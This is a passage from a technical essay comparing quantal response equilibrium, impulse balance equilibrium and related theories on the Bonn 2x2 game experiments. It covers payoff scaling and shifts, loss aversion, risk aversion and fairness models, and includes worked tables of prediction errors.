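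λ may differ between games, which is the argument for estimating it separately for each. QRE says that people respond to payoffs with some noise, but it doesn't require the noise to be the same in an easy game and a confusing one. Friedman and Mauersberger's suspicion that some decisions are more complex than others also supports separate values. If they are right, QRE with a single λ could fit poorly only because people are not equally noisy in every game, even if they do respond noisily to payoffs.

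Separate estimates of λ help examine the first claim, because QRE can't produce every outcome even when λ is chosen freely, but they are much less useful for comparing QRE with a theory that has no parameter to adjust.

A middle course is to estimate λ on some games and test it on others. The recomputation allows a rough version of this. Of the values 0.5, 1 and 2, a λ of 1 gives the smallest error in the constant-sum games, and it is also the best of the three in the other six games. This is an easy test, however, because the two sets of games have the same payoff differences and the participants came from the same university.

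### Prediction and fitting

Brunner and colleagues also applied the five theories to data from earlier experiments, including four games that McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber had studied, and considered adding loss aversion to the other theories. Selten, Chmura and Goerg count four estimates by Brunner and colleagues for each theory with a parameter. The estimates of λ range from 0, which means random choice, to 3.62. The estimated sample sizes range from 1 to 12 for action-sampling and from 1 to 6 for payoff-sampling.

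Differences in the unit of payoff could explain some of the variation in λ, but not the variation in the sample sizes, which aren't measured in payoff units. Small data sets could also contribute. The four games of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber supplied only eight independent groups, compared with 108 in Bonn, and Selten, Chmura and Goerg doubt that it is reasonable to estimate parameters from so few. They also argue that estimates from a handful of very similar games don't generalize to a wider class of games. Having so few groups weakens the evidence both for and against a stable λ, since noisy estimates would vary even if the true value were constant.

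The deeper disagreement is about the purpose of a parameter. Brunner and colleagues, as quoted by Selten, Chmura and Goerg, accept that having no parameter can be attractive in theory but write that it "makes the model less suitable for empirical applications". The best form of the argument is that people differ in experience, attention and motivation, and a model needs some way to reflect this. A theory without a parameter makes the same prediction for beginners and experts, so if the prediction is wrong for one group, a researcher can only reject or change the theory.

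Selten, Chmura and Goerg take the opposite view. They argue that a theory without parameters makes a clear prediction before the experiment, which can then be checked against the data. A theory with parameters may fit the data well afterwards, but they question what can be learned about behaviour from that fit if the estimates vary so much even among the simplest games. This is a strong argument against treating a good fit as a successful prediction. It is weaker when researchers fix the parameter in advance, as they could now do by using the Bonn estimate of 1.05 in a new experiment with comparable payoffs.

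The two sides also disagree about whether IBE is free of parameters. Brunner and colleagues describe its double weight on losses as a loss-aversion coefficient calibrated to 2. Selten, Chmura and Goerg reply that the weight comes from the idea that a player who falls below the security level has two reasons for regret, not from an estimate. Earlier auction studies did estimate parameters for impulse balance, but these concerned reactions to losing an auction, not to losing money. The reply shows that nobody tuned the weight to the twelve games, but giving the two reasons exactly equal weight remains an assumption.

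Economists studying online auctions can often see what people did but not how much they valued the outcome. To test how well each theory could recover such missing values, Noti hid one payoff at a time in the Bonn games, used the theory to estimate it from the observed frequencies, and compared the estimate with the true payoff.

Game 3 can illustrate the method. Suppose that player 1's payoff for Up and Left is an unknown number x. Under QRE, the expected advantage of Up must equal the logarithm of the odds of Up divided by λ:

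q_L · x − [7q_L + 10(1 − q_L)] = ln(p_U / (1 − p_U)) / λ.

The true payoff x is 8. With the observed frequencies (0.163, 0.793) and a λ of 1.05, QRE gives 7.6. Nash equilibrium requires the advantage to be zero, which gives 9.6. Player 1's balance equation in IBE gives 7.9. With the faulty λ of 8.84, QRE would have given 9.4, almost as far off as the Nash answer.

Across the Bonn games, Noti found that all four alternatives gave more accurate estimates than Nash equilibrium. She also compared them with quantal regret, a method that assumes people are more likely to act in ways that leave them with less regret over the whole series of rounds. The four theories' estimates were close to the true payoff more often, but some were very far off, so quantal regret had the lower mean squared error.

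These results support the four theories as practical tools, but they do not show that a parameter makes a theory more useful. Noti's QRE method requires a value for λ, and the value used, 1.05, came from an analysis with all the payoffs known. In a real auction, an economist would have to take λ from another source or estimate it together with the missing payoff, and the equation for player 1 can't determine both. IBE requires only the other payoffs and the observed frequencies.

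Selten, Chmura and Goerg suggest that future research could derive the parameters from the structure of the game or from people's cognitive abilities, such as memory. For the sampling theories, researchers could check whether people who can remember more items behave as if they used larger samples. Selten and Chmura had collected some of the necessary data in Bonn, where participants in some sessions took a short-term memory test before playing, but the 2008 paper did not use the results.

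## How the two predictions react when payoffs are multiplied or shifted

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and impulse balance equilibrium (IBE) fit the Bonn data about equally well, so overall accuracy barely distinguishes them. Their predictions differ more sharply in how they respond to changes in the payoff table. Multiplying all payoffs by four changes QRE's prediction, if λ is fixed, but not IBE's. Adding the same number to both of player 1's payoffs in one column leaves QRE's prediction unchanged but usually changes IBE's. Existing experiments include both kinds of change.

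### Why the predictions differ

Suppose an experimenter multiplies all of player 1's payoffs by a positive number k. The expected advantage of Up, A, becomes kA, and the logit formula gives the probability of Up as

1 / (1 + exp(−λkA)).

Multiplying both players' payoffs by k makes a player with precision λ choose as a player with precision λk would at the original payoffs. The new QRE at λ is therefore the original game's QRE at λk. In game 3, doubling all payoffs moves the prediction for λ = 1 from (0.167, 0.763) to (0.196, 0.845), which is the original game's prediction for λ = 2.

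This concerns real stakes rather than units. If the experimenter doubles the points but halves the money paid for each point, a researcher who measures λ in money predicts no change.

In IBE, k cancels. Multiplication keeps a player's payoffs in the same order, so the security level s becomes ks. A payoff x above the security level becomes, after halving the gain,

ks + (kx − ks)/2 = k[s + (x − s)/2].

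Multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant k makes every impulse that player can receive k times as large. IBE depends only on the ratios c = c*_L/c*_R and d = d*_U/d*_D, so it stays the same even if the experimenter multiplies only one player's payoffs. For game 3 it remains (0.161, 0.765).

Now suppose the experimenter adds r to both of player 1's payoffs in the Right column. Player 2 goes Right with probability 1 − q_L, so the expected payoffs of Up and Down both rise by (1 − q_L) · r, and the difference between them stays the same. QRE depends only on such differences, so its prediction doesn't change. The same is true of adding a constant to both of player 2's payoffs in one row.

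Adding a constant r to one column of a player's payoffs usually changes the IBE prediction, because it changes how far those payoffs are from the security level and can change the security level itself. Adding r to all four of the player's payoffs has no effect, because the security level also rises by r.

Selten and Chmura also explain that action-sampling players care only about which strategy is the better reply, which doesn't change when payoffs are multiplied or shifted. Payoff-sampling players compare total earnings from two separate samples. Right may appear a different number of times in each sample, so a shift can change which total is higher.

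| Concept | Multiply a player's payoffs | Add a constant to one column or row |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | No change | No change |
| QRE, fixed λ | Changes | No change |
| Action-sampling | No change | No change |
| Payoff-sampling | No change | Can change |
| IBE | No change | Usually changes |

### Multiplying payoffs by four

Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested the effect of multiplying payoffs in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games...* (2000). In their game A, player 1 earns 9 at (Up, Left) and 1 at (Down, Right), and player 2 earns 1 in each of the other two cells. All other payoffs are zero. Game B multiplies player 2's payoffs by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Game D is game A with player 1's 9 replaced by 4.

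Eight independent groups produced 1,800 plays of game A, 1,200 each of games B and C, and 600 of game D. The table uses the average frequencies for these games from Friedman's *Stochastic Equilibria*. The last two columns show each game's maximum-likelihood λ, in the payoff units above, and the resulting QRE.

| Game | Observed | Nash | IBE | Best λ | QRE at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.64, 0.24) | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.75, 0.25) | 5.5 | (0.69, 0.11) |
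| B | (0.63, 0.24) | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.8 | (0.71, 0.21) |
| C | (0.59, 0.26) | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.75, 0.25) | 2.1 | (0.63, 0.11) |
| D | (0.55, 0.33) | (0.50, 0.20) | (0.667, 0.333) | 7 | (0.59, 0.21) |

With λ fixed at 5.5, QRE predicts that player 1 will choose Up 69 percent of the time in game A but only 55 percent in games B and C. Higher stakes should make player 2 choose Left slightly less often, which removes most of player 1's incentive to choose Up. In the experiment, the frequency of Up fell by one percentage point in game B and by five in game C, while the frequency of Left stayed the same in game B and rose by two points in game C. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber concluded that their data gave little support to the predicted effects of payoff size.

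The estimates of λ show the same problem. If multiplying both players' payoffs by four had no effect on behaviour, λ would fall to a quarter of its value, from 5.5 to about 1.4. It falls to 2.1, which offsets most of the increase in stakes. λ changes much less between games A and D, which have a similar overall payoff scale.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also extended QRE to let λ differ between people, and this version fitted significantly better. People probably do differ in how consistently they choose the better strategy. But this version is still sensitive to stakes, because multiplying the payoffs by four has the same effect as multiplying each person's λ by four.

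IBE correctly predicts that multiplication makes little difference. Its predictions for player 2 are within about a percentage point in all four games, but it overstates how often player 1 chooses Up by 11 to 16 points. QRE's predictions are closer for player 1, but even with a separate λ for each game, it understates how often player 2 chooses Left by 12 to 15 points in games A, C and D. The two theories have the same average squared error, about 0.017, although QRE uses four fitted numbers and IBE uses none.

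IBE fits better than QRE by maximum likelihood. Friedman reports negative log-likelihoods, for which lower values mean a better fit. The total is about 6,100 for IBE, compared with about 6,185 for QRE with a separate λ for each game and about 6,285 with a single λ. The two measures give different results because likelihood penalises QRE more heavily for predicting that Left will be rare when it is fairly common.

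When Brunner and colleagues fitted the five theories to games A to D, their parameter estimates differed greatly from the Bonn estimates, but the ranking of the theories was similar. Selten, Chmura and Goerg point out in their 2011 reply that the sampling theories still did better than QRE and that IBE did at least as well as QRE. The likelihoods above also support the result for IBE.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether payoff size affects behavior. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, cites studies that found no effect in betting games, public goods games, and games with three or four strategies per player and no dominant strategy. Other studies found effects in ultimatum games and in the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing prize. Friedman's impression is that the effects are usually small unless the increase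 in stakes is very large and the game requires several steps of reasoning. IBE's prediction of no effect may therefore be too strong for some games, but it is a good approximation for games A to C.

### Adding a constant: the six Bonn pairs

In each of the six Bonn pairs, the second game adds a constant to player 1's payoffs in the Right column and to player 2's payoffs in the Up row, so the pairs test the effect of shifting payoffs. QRE makes the same prediction for both games in a pair as long as λ is the same.

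For the first pair, the constant is 4.

| Game 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

| Game 7 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 12 | 4, 22 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 14, 8 |

Player 1's security level is 9 in both games. Choosing Up against Right leaves player 1 nine points below that level in game 1 and five below it in game 7. The impulse toward Down therefore falls from 9.5 to 7.5, while the impulse toward Up remains 0.5.

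Player 2's security level rises from 8 to 9. The 8 points that player 2 earns from Right against Down now count as a loss, which doubles the impulse toward Left from 0.5 to 1. The impulse toward Right remains 5. The ratio c rises from 0.053 to 0.067 and d falls from 10 to 5, so the IBE moves from (0.068, 0.580) to (0.104, 0.634).

Player 1's observed frequency of Up rose from 0.079 to 0.141, while player 2's frequency of Left fell from 0.690 to 0.564. IBE correctly predicts the rise in Up but wrongly predicts that Left would rise too. QRE is wrong about both players because it predicts no change. The fall in Left is more than three times the standard error implied by the variation between groups, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

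The next table shows the changes from the first game to the second in each pair, in percentage points.

| Pair | Constant | Up, observed | Up, IBE | Left, observed | Left, IBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 4 | +6.2 | +3.6 | −12.6 | +5.4 |
| 2 and 8 | 3 | +3.3 | +8.6 | +5.9 | +7.0 |
| 3 and 9 | 3 | +9.1 | +2.7 | +3.4 | −0.1 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | +8.0 | +4.5 | −3.7 | +1.4 |
| 5 and 11 | 2 | +0.4 | +5.7 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
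| 6 and 12 | 2 | −0.6 | +6.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

IBE predicts that Up will be played more often in all six pairs, and it was in five of them. If each change were equally likely to go either way, five or more increases would occur about 11 percent of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. For Left, IBE correctly predicts the direction of change in only two pairs.

The sizes of the changes are a bigger problem for IBE. The three pairs in which it predicts the largest rises in Up are the three in which Up changed least. IBE correctly predicts that these shifts can affect behavior, but the security level does not explain when the effect is largest.

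Payoff-sampling equilibrium predicts the direction of change slightly better. The predictions that Selten and Chmura published for a sample size of six match the direction of change in Up in five pairs and in Left in three. They correctly include the small fall in Up between games 6 and 12, but wrongly include a fall between games 1 and 7.

Kindness or attempts to cooperate could also explain some of the changes. In games 7 to 12, player 1 gives player 2 the added constant by choosing Up, and player 2 gives player 1 the same amount by choosing Right. Players who care about the opponent's earnings, or hope for favours in return, would therefore choose Up more often and Left less often, as happened in the first pair, the fourth and, very slightly, the fifth. These data can't separate this explanation from the change in security levels, because the same constants create both. An experiment could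 separate them by adding the constant only to player 1's payoffs when player 2 chooses Right. Choosing Up would then no longer be a favour to player 2, but IBE would still predict more Up.

### Outcomes that no regular QRE allows

The paired games test QRE on the assumption that players respond to payoffs in the same way in both games. A weaker test looks at each game separately and asks whether any regular response rule, logit or not, could produce the observed frequencies. For every Bonn game, the general formula that Friedman gives for the regular QRE region allows the same two kinds of outcome as in game 3, apart from boundary points:

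- p_U is below its Nash value, and q_L is between one half and its Nash value.
- p_U is between its Nash value and one half, and q_L is below one half.

The average frequencies meet one of these conditions in eight games, but not in games 2, 7, 8 and 10. In each of those games, player 1 chose Up more often than Nash equilibrium predicts, which made Right the better strategy for player 2, but player 2 still chose Left more than half the time.

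| Game | Observed | Nash | Average gain to player 2 from Right over Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.217, 0.527) | (0.182, 0.727) | 0.39 points |
| 7 | (0.141, 0.564) | (0.091, 0.909) | 0.55 points |
| 8 | (0.250, 0.586) | (0.182, 0.727) | 0.75 points |
| 10 | (0.366, 0.699) | (0.364, 0.818) | 0.03 points |

Game 10 is outside the region by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the likely sampling error. The other three games are harder to interpret because an average can be outside the region even when every group is inside it. In game 2, for example, a group at (0.15, 0.70) and another at (0.30, 0.35) would both be consistent with regular QRE, but their average, (0.225, 0.525), would not. This average is close to the one Selten and Chmura observed.

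In game 7, the groups were too similar for this explanation to work. The nearest point in the region is 0.050 from the observed average. If all six groups had been inside the region, their mean squared distance from the observed average would have been at least 0.0025, but Selten and Chmura report only 0.0018. At least two of the six groups must have been outside. In games 2 and 8 the groups varied more, so the averages alone do not rule out regular QRE.

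Even a single group's frequencies are averages over 200 rounds, so if its behaviour moved from one part of the region to the other during the session, its average could fall outside the region. The Game 7 data are therefore evidence against each group playing one stable regular QRE, but they don't prove that players were insensitive to payoffs in every part of the session.

IBE allows some of the outcomes that regular QRE excludes, because people who balance their regrets need not favour the strategy that pays more. Its predictions for games 7 and 8 are outside the region that regular QRE allows, on the same side as the observed averages. Its predictions for games 2 and 12 are also outside, but the observed average in game 12 was inside. In game 2, IBE puts one frequency below its Nash value and the other below one half, but both observed frequencies were above those values.

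### Why QRE cannot ignore both changes

A different response rule could make QRE insensitive to multiplying the payoffs, but QRE would then be sensitive to adding a constant to them. Friedman proves that no regular QRE can be insensitive to both, and the reasoning is short when there are two strategies.

Suppose that Up has an expected payoff of 6 and Down has an expected payoff of 4. Doubling both gives 12 and 8. A rule that ignores added constants must give the same choice probabilities for 12 and 8 as for 8 and 4, since the two pairs differ only by a constant of 4. Going from 6 and 4 to 8 and 4 raises only Up's expected payoff, so any regular rule must make Up more likely. Doubling the payoffs therefore changes the choice probabilities.

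The Luce rule avoids this by using ratios. In its simplest form, it gives Up a probability of 6/(6 + 4), or 60 percent, and doubling the payoffs makes no difference. But adding 10 to each payoff lowers the probability to 16/(16 + 14), or 53 percent. The rule also works only with positive payoffs.

Friedman shows that a rule that ignores added constants and reacts only very slightly to multiplication would make choices nearly random. If halving the payoffs never changed the probability of Up, that probability would be the same for a payoff difference of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on toward zero. At zero, the player chooses each strategy half the time. Because a regular rule changes smoothly, the probability would have to be one half for every difference. A QRE that ignores added constants therefore can't explain departures from Nash equilibrium without also predicting that the size of the stakes affects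 choices.

### Noise in beliefs instead of choices

Friedman's alternative, noisy belief equilibrium, puts the noise in beliefs instead of choices. Players always choose the best reply to their beliefs, which vary randomly around the opponent's true choice frequencies. Half of the beliefs are too high and half are too low, and beliefs shift upward when the true frequency rises.

In game A, Up is the better choice whenever player 1 believes that player 2 goes Left with a probability above 10 percent, the Nash value of q_L. The probability of Up is therefore the probability that a random belief exceeds 10 percent. Multiplying payoffs or adding a constant to a column doesn't change this threshold, so the equilibrium stays the same. Raising player 1's payoff for Up and Left lowers the threshold, which produces the own-payoff effect.

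To get numbers, Friedman takes the logarithm of the opponent's true odds and adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation τ (tau). Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function and q_N for the Nash value of q_L, the probability of Up is

p_U = Φ([ln(q_L/(1 − q_L)) − ln(q_N/(1 − q_N))] / τ).

A corresponding equation gives q_L. With τ = 1.4, which is close to the best-fitting value, the prediction is (0.747, 0.220) for games A, B and C and (0.665, 0.312) for game D. These pairs are close to the IBE predictions and have the same main weakness, which is that the predicted probability of Up is too high.

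A single τ fits all four games almost as well as separate values do. The negative log-likelihood rises only from 6,089 to 6,091, compared with an increase of 100 for QRE. When Friedman estimated each model on one game and used it to predict another, noisy belief equilibrium predicted better than QRE in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The two models fitted about equally well when estimated separately for each game.

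The advantage of noisy belief equilibrium is less clear in the Bonn data. It fits better than QRE with one parameter for all twelve games, but QRE fits slightly better in ten of the twelve when each game has its own parameter. For both models, Friedman's tests also reject a constant amount of noise across the Bonn games. Differences in scale can't explain these rejections, because each player's payoff differences add up to 11 in all of these games.

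Noisy belief equilibrium doesn't explain QRE's problems in the paired games either. It predicts no change within a pair, and Friedman proves that in any single completely mixed 2x2 game it allows exactly the same outcomes as regular QRE. Games 2, 7, 8 and 10 are therefore just as hard to reconcile with it as with QRE.

Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested the assumptions about beliefs by asking participants what they expected their opponents to do in six matching pennies games that differed only in one of player 1's payoffs. Beliefs shifted in the same direction as opponents' behaviour, as the theory requires, but they were biased. Participants in the role of player 1 slightly underestimated how far player 2's choices were from an even split, while those in the role of player 2 greatly overestimated how often player 1 would choose the action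 that looked attractive at first sight.

Noise in beliefs explained more of player 2's behaviour and noise in choices more of player 1's, so leaving out either made the predictions worse. But participants received no feedback between games. Two hundred rounds of feedback, as in the Bonn experiments, might have corrected some of the bias in their beliefs.

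## How much of the fit comes from loss aversion

Impulse balance equilibrium (IBE) assumes that players balance their regrets and that a loss counts twice as much as a missed gain. In the 2008 comparison, quantal response equilibrium (QRE) and the sampling theories did not include loss aversion. Brunner and colleagues objected in 2011 that loss aversion is "hardwired" into IBE, which makes the comparison uneven. When they added loss aversion to the other non-Nash theories, those theories outperformed IBE on data from earlier experiments. If IBE fits well mainly because of loss aversion, its fit is weak evidence that people balance regrets.

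### A game with safe and risky choices

Brunner and colleagues' main example was a game from Goeree and colleagues, with payoffs in cents.

| Safe-and-risky game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up is the safe choice for player 1 and Left is the safe choice for player 2. Each pays either 160 or 200, while the risky choices pay 370 or 10. Goeree and colleagues report that six groups of 10 to 12 students in Virginia and California played ten rounds with random rematching, although Selten and Chmura give the length as 40 rounds. The average frequencies were 0.47 for Up and 0.65 for Left, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 in the Nash equilibrium. Player 2 chose Left more than half the time in all six groups.

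No regular QRE can produce that result if players care only about expected money. If player 2 chose Left more than half the time, Down would pay player 1 more than Up, so player 1 would choose Down more than half the time. But then Right would pay player 2 more than Left, so player 2 would choose Left less than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

IBE has no such difficulty. Both players have a security level of 160. In the transformed game, a player who makes the safe choice and misses 370 receives an impulse of 85, and a player who makes the risky choice and gets 10 receives an impulse of 150. With the original payoffs, these impulses would be 170 and 150. The loss weight therefore makes getting 10 a bigger regret than missing 370, which raises the prediction for Left from 0.47 to 0.64.

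The next table gives the errors of four theories on both versions of the payoffs, using the best-fitting λ for QRE and sample size for action-sampling. The error is the squared distance from the average frequencies.

| Theory | Original payoffs | Error | Transformed payoffs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.035 | (0.36, 0.64) | 0.012 |
| QRE | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.022 | (0.47, 0.66) | 0.0001 |
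| Action-sampling | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.022 | (0.47, 0.63) | 0.0002 |
| Impulse balancing | (0.50, 0.47) | 0.033 | (0.50, 0.64) | 0.001 |

On the original payoffs, QRE fits best with a λ of zero, which is pure guessing. IBE in its usual form, which uses transformed payoffs, fits far better than the other theories in their usual forms. When every theory uses the transformed payoffs, QRE and action-sampling fit slightly better than IBE. Selten, Chmura and Goerg describe Brunner and colleagues' results in the same way, and add that payoff-sampling also fits better than IBE.

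IBE's success in this game comes from the loss weight, because impulse balancing without it does little better than Nash. Judging by how much the six groups varied, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.002. The gaps between IBE, QRE and action-sampling on the transformed payoffs are smaller than that, so their final ranking is much less meaningful.

### The same change in the Bonn games

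Selten, Chmura and Goerg replied that if loss aversion improved the other theories in general, it should also improve them in the twelve Bonn games. Instead, Nash and both sampling theories fitted significantly worse on the transformed payoffs, and the fit of QRE did not change significantly overall. QRE fitted significantly worse in the constant-sum games and significantly better in the others. The 2008 paper had made the same comparison but left out QRE, because its faulty QRE predictions were so close to the Nash predictions.

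The published averages are enough to show how large these effects are. Each cell below gives the theory-specific error on the original payoffs, then on the transformed payoffs. The QRE row uses λ = 1 throughout, which may not be the best value for the transformed payoffs.

| Theory | Constant-sum games | Other games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.0225 → 0.0532 | 0.0292 → 0.0565 | 0.0258 → 0.0548 |
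| QRE, λ = 1 | 0.0023 → 0.0055 | 0.0075 → 0.0043 | 0.0049 → 0.0049 |
| Impulse balancing | 0.0156 → 0.0037 | 0.0164 → 0.0035 | 0.0160 → 0.0036 |

QRE probably fits the non-constant-sum games better after the transformation because its predictions can then differ between the two games in a pair. For example, on the transformed payoffs it predicts that player 1 will choose Up 19 percent of the time in game 3 and 25 percent in game 9. The observed frequencies were 16 and 25 percent.

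Impulse balancing without the loss weight has a lower error than Nash but a much higher error than QRE. Adding the weight removes more than three quarters of the remaining error. These figures are consistent with Selten and Chmura's 2008 conclusion that the transformation is important but "not the only reason" for IBE's success. They also support Brunner and colleagues' complaint, because IBE needs the loss weight to compete with QRE on the Bonn data.

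Selten, Chmura and Goerg argue that something other than the transformation must contribute to IBE's fit, since the transformation does not help the other theories. They point out that IBE is the only one of the five theories in which players do not try to optimise at all. But there is a simpler reason why the transformation helps impulse balancing and harms Nash. In all twelve games, Nash predicts too much Left, while impulse balancing on the original payoffs predicts too little. The transformation raises the predicted frequency of Left in both theories, except for Nash in game 12, where it stays the same, so it corrects impulse balancing's error and enlarges Nash's.

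This makes the Bonn games a poor test of whether people are loss-averse. IBE's fit might have improved just as much with another change to the payoffs that raised the prediction for Left by a similar amount.

### Games in which the loss weight has no effect

One way to test regret balancing separately is with games in which the loss weight doesn't change the prediction. This happens when each player's lowest payoff is zero and can result from either strategy. The security level is then zero and no payoff lies below it, so the transformation halves every payoff. This halves every impulse, so they still balance at the same point.

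The transformation doesn't improve the fit of the other theories in such games either. Halving every payoff doesn't change the predictions of Nash equilibrium or the sampling theories, and in QRE, doubling λ cancels the effect.

Ochs's games have this structure, as do games A to D of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, where IBE fitted at least as well as QRE. Regret balancing can therefore fit as well as ordinary QRE without loss aversion, although it overestimated how often player 1 would choose Up.

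IBE fits the Ochs game with a payoff of 4 less well. It predicts (0.667, 0.333), but the frequencies in rounds 33 to 48 were (0.610, 0.302). QRE with a fitted λ came much closer to these frequencies.

### Is a loss weight of 2 a parameter?

Brunner and colleagues regard the double weight on losses as a calibrated parameter, while Selten, Chmura and Goerg derive it from a player's two reasons for regret. In support, they note that earlier work, including the bidding experiment on the winner's curse, had already counted losses double, so the weight was not introduced for the Bonn games.

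Tavoni (2009) makes a different objection in *Incorporating Fairness Motives into the Impulse Balance Equilibrium and Quantal Response Equilibrium*. The transformation changes each game differently, so Tavoni sees it as much like a parameter that can take a different value in every game. The comparison is only partly right, because a researcher would fit a separate λ to each game's data, whereas the payoff table alone determines the transformation.

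Varying the weight on losses is a more direct test. Here an impulse equals the missed payoff plus (w − 1) times any loss, so w = 1 gives losses no extra weight and w = 2 gives IBE. The table shows the average error in the Bonn games.

| Loss weight w | Constant-sum games | Other games | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0156 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 1.5 | 0.0071 | 0.0057 | 0.0064 |
| 2 | 0.0037 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 |
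| 2.5 | 0.0028 | 0.0049 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 0.0080 | 0.0056 |

A weight of 2 is close to the value that best fits these data, so fitting the weight would improve IBE only slightly. With a weight of 1.5 or 3, IBE would still fit far better than Nash, but its error would be higher than QRE's 0.0049 with λ = 1.

Brunner and colleagues are therefore right that the weight on losses matters and that a theorist could have chosen another. But nobody used the test data to choose it, so IBE deserves credit for a prediction made in advance. Its place among the four alternatives to Nash still depends on a weight that its basic idea does not determine.

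### Risk aversion in QRE

Goeree and colleagues had instead explained the safe-and-risky game by keeping QRE and assuming that players are risk-averse, with a utility of x^(1 − r) for a payoff of x. Utility is proportional to the payoff when r is 0 and is its square root when r is 0.5, so in the second case quadrupling the payoff only doubles the utility.

They estimated r together with the amount of noise in three sets of data and got 0.42 for the Ochs games, 0.44 for the safe-and-risky game and 0.43 for games A to D. This agreement is more impressive than the fit in the safe-and-risky game alone, where the model has two parameters to explain two frequencies.

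The participants in the safe-and-risky game also made ten choices outside the game, each between a safe lottery that paid 200 or 160 and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both lotteries in each choice, and ranged from 10 to 100 percent across the ten choices. The estimate of the risk aversion parameter r from these choices was 0.31. With the risk aversion and noise estimated from the lotteries, QRE came close to the behaviour in the game, although it predicted slightly too little Left.

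Risk aversion and IBE's loss weight are almost impossible to tell apart in this game. On a scale from 0 for the worst payoff to 1 for the best, a risk-averse player with an r of 0.44 values payoffs of 160 and 200 at 0.57 and 0.66. IBE's loss weight, which halves gains above the security level, gives values of 0.59 and 0.67. Brunner and colleagues' result therefore shows that the theories need some change that makes the risky choice less attractive, but it cannot show that this change must be loss aversion.

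Games A to D can separate loss aversion from risk aversion, because the loss weight has no effect there while risk aversion does. Goeree and colleagues report a negative log-likelihood of 5,929 for risk-averse QRE with one r and one noise parameter for all four games. The figure is about 6,100 for IBE and 6,285 for QRE with one λ and no risk aversion. The lowest value any theory could reach on the average frequencies is about 5,913, so risk-averse QRE fits almost as well as possible.

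It does so partly because risk aversion reduces the appeal of player 1's largest payoff, which ordinary QRE and IBE both exaggerate. Risk aversion also reduces the effect of higher stakes. With an r of 0.43, multiplying a payoff by four makes its utility only about 2.2 times as large. Goeree and colleagues found that quadrupling player 1's payoffs between games B and C should then have almost no effect on behaviour, which matches the experimental result.

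Giving IBE the same utility function does not improve its fit much. In game A, its prediction moves from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.65, 0.35), while the observed frequencies were (0.64, 0.24). The prediction for player 1 becomes nearly perfect, but the one for player 2 gets worse by about the same amount.

The noise parameter in risk-averse QRE still varies between experiments. The three estimates were 0.010, 0.150 and 0.042, with lower numbers meaning less noise. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, participants and procedures cause this variation. A researcher could therefore apply an estimate of r to a new game with some confidence, but not an estimate of the noise.

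They also tried a model with distorted probabilities instead of risk aversion, and it fitted about equally well. But the estimates implied that people give small probabilities too little weight, the opposite of what prospect theory, the standard account of such distortions, predicts.

### Fairness in place of loss aversion

Tavoni removed the loss weight from IBE and assumed instead that players dislike unequal payoffs. This assumption comes from a 1999 model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A player's utility is

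own payoff − α · (amount by which the other player earns more) − β · (amount by which the other player earns less).

Only one of the two amounts can be positive in any cell. In the model, α measures envy and β measures guilt, and β cannot exceed α. In game 9, for example, player 1 earns 3 and player 2 earns 17 if they choose Up and Right. With α = 0.24 and β = 0.15, that outcome is worth −0.4 to player 1 and 14.9 to player 2.

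Tavoni applied the idea to IBE and QRE in the six non-constant-sum Bonn games, with the same parameters for all players. In the table, "fitted" means Tavoni chose one set of parameters for all six games, and "predicted" means the parameters for each game came from the other five. The errors are twice those Tavoni reports, to match the scale of the earlier tables.

| Theory | Fitted parameters | Error when fitted | Error when predicted |
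|---|---|---|---|
| QRE with fairness | 3 | 0.0029 | 0.0043 |
| IBE | 0 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| IBE with fairness, no loss weight | 2 | 0.0056 | 0.0113 |
| Impulse balancing, no loss weight | 0 | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |
| Nash | 0 | 0.0296 | 0.0296 |

Tavoni ranks QRE with fairness first, followed by IBE, IBE with fairness, ordinary QRE and Nash. The paper gives no error for ordinary QRE and appeared before λ was corrected. With a λ of 1, however, ordinary QRE has an error of 0.0075 in these games, which would still put it fourth.

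IBE's second place is less secure, because Tavoni's figure for it contains a mistake. The paper uses (0.496, 0.575) as IBE's prediction for game 12, but the IBE formula gives (0.466, 0.604), which matches the value in Selten and Chmura and is closer to the data. Correcting this lowers IBE's average error from 0.0043 to 0.0035. With this correction, QRE with fairness still fits better when its parameters are estimated from all six games, but IBE is more accurate at predicting games left out of the estimation.

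Fairness can replace much of what the loss weight contributes to IBE, but not reliably. Most of the fairness version's error comes from game 7. Without that game, its fitted error falls to 0.0015, compared with 0.0039 for ordinary IBE on Tavoni's figures. Tavoni suggests that game 7 is unusual because its equilibrium probabilities are so extreme, which may be true. But leaving out the game a model predicts worst always improves its fit, and here it also raises the estimates of envy and guilt from about 0.16 to about 0.26.

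The evidence for fairness is also narrow. Tavoni fitted up to three parameters to twelve average frequencies and did not test the constant-sum games, where payoffs can be just as unequal. In game 1, player 1 earns nothing and player 2 earns 18 if they choose Up and Right. If people dislike inequality, this dislike should affect their behaviour there too, and the same values of α and β should improve the predictions for both kinds of game.

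## Whether play settles down, and what learning models show

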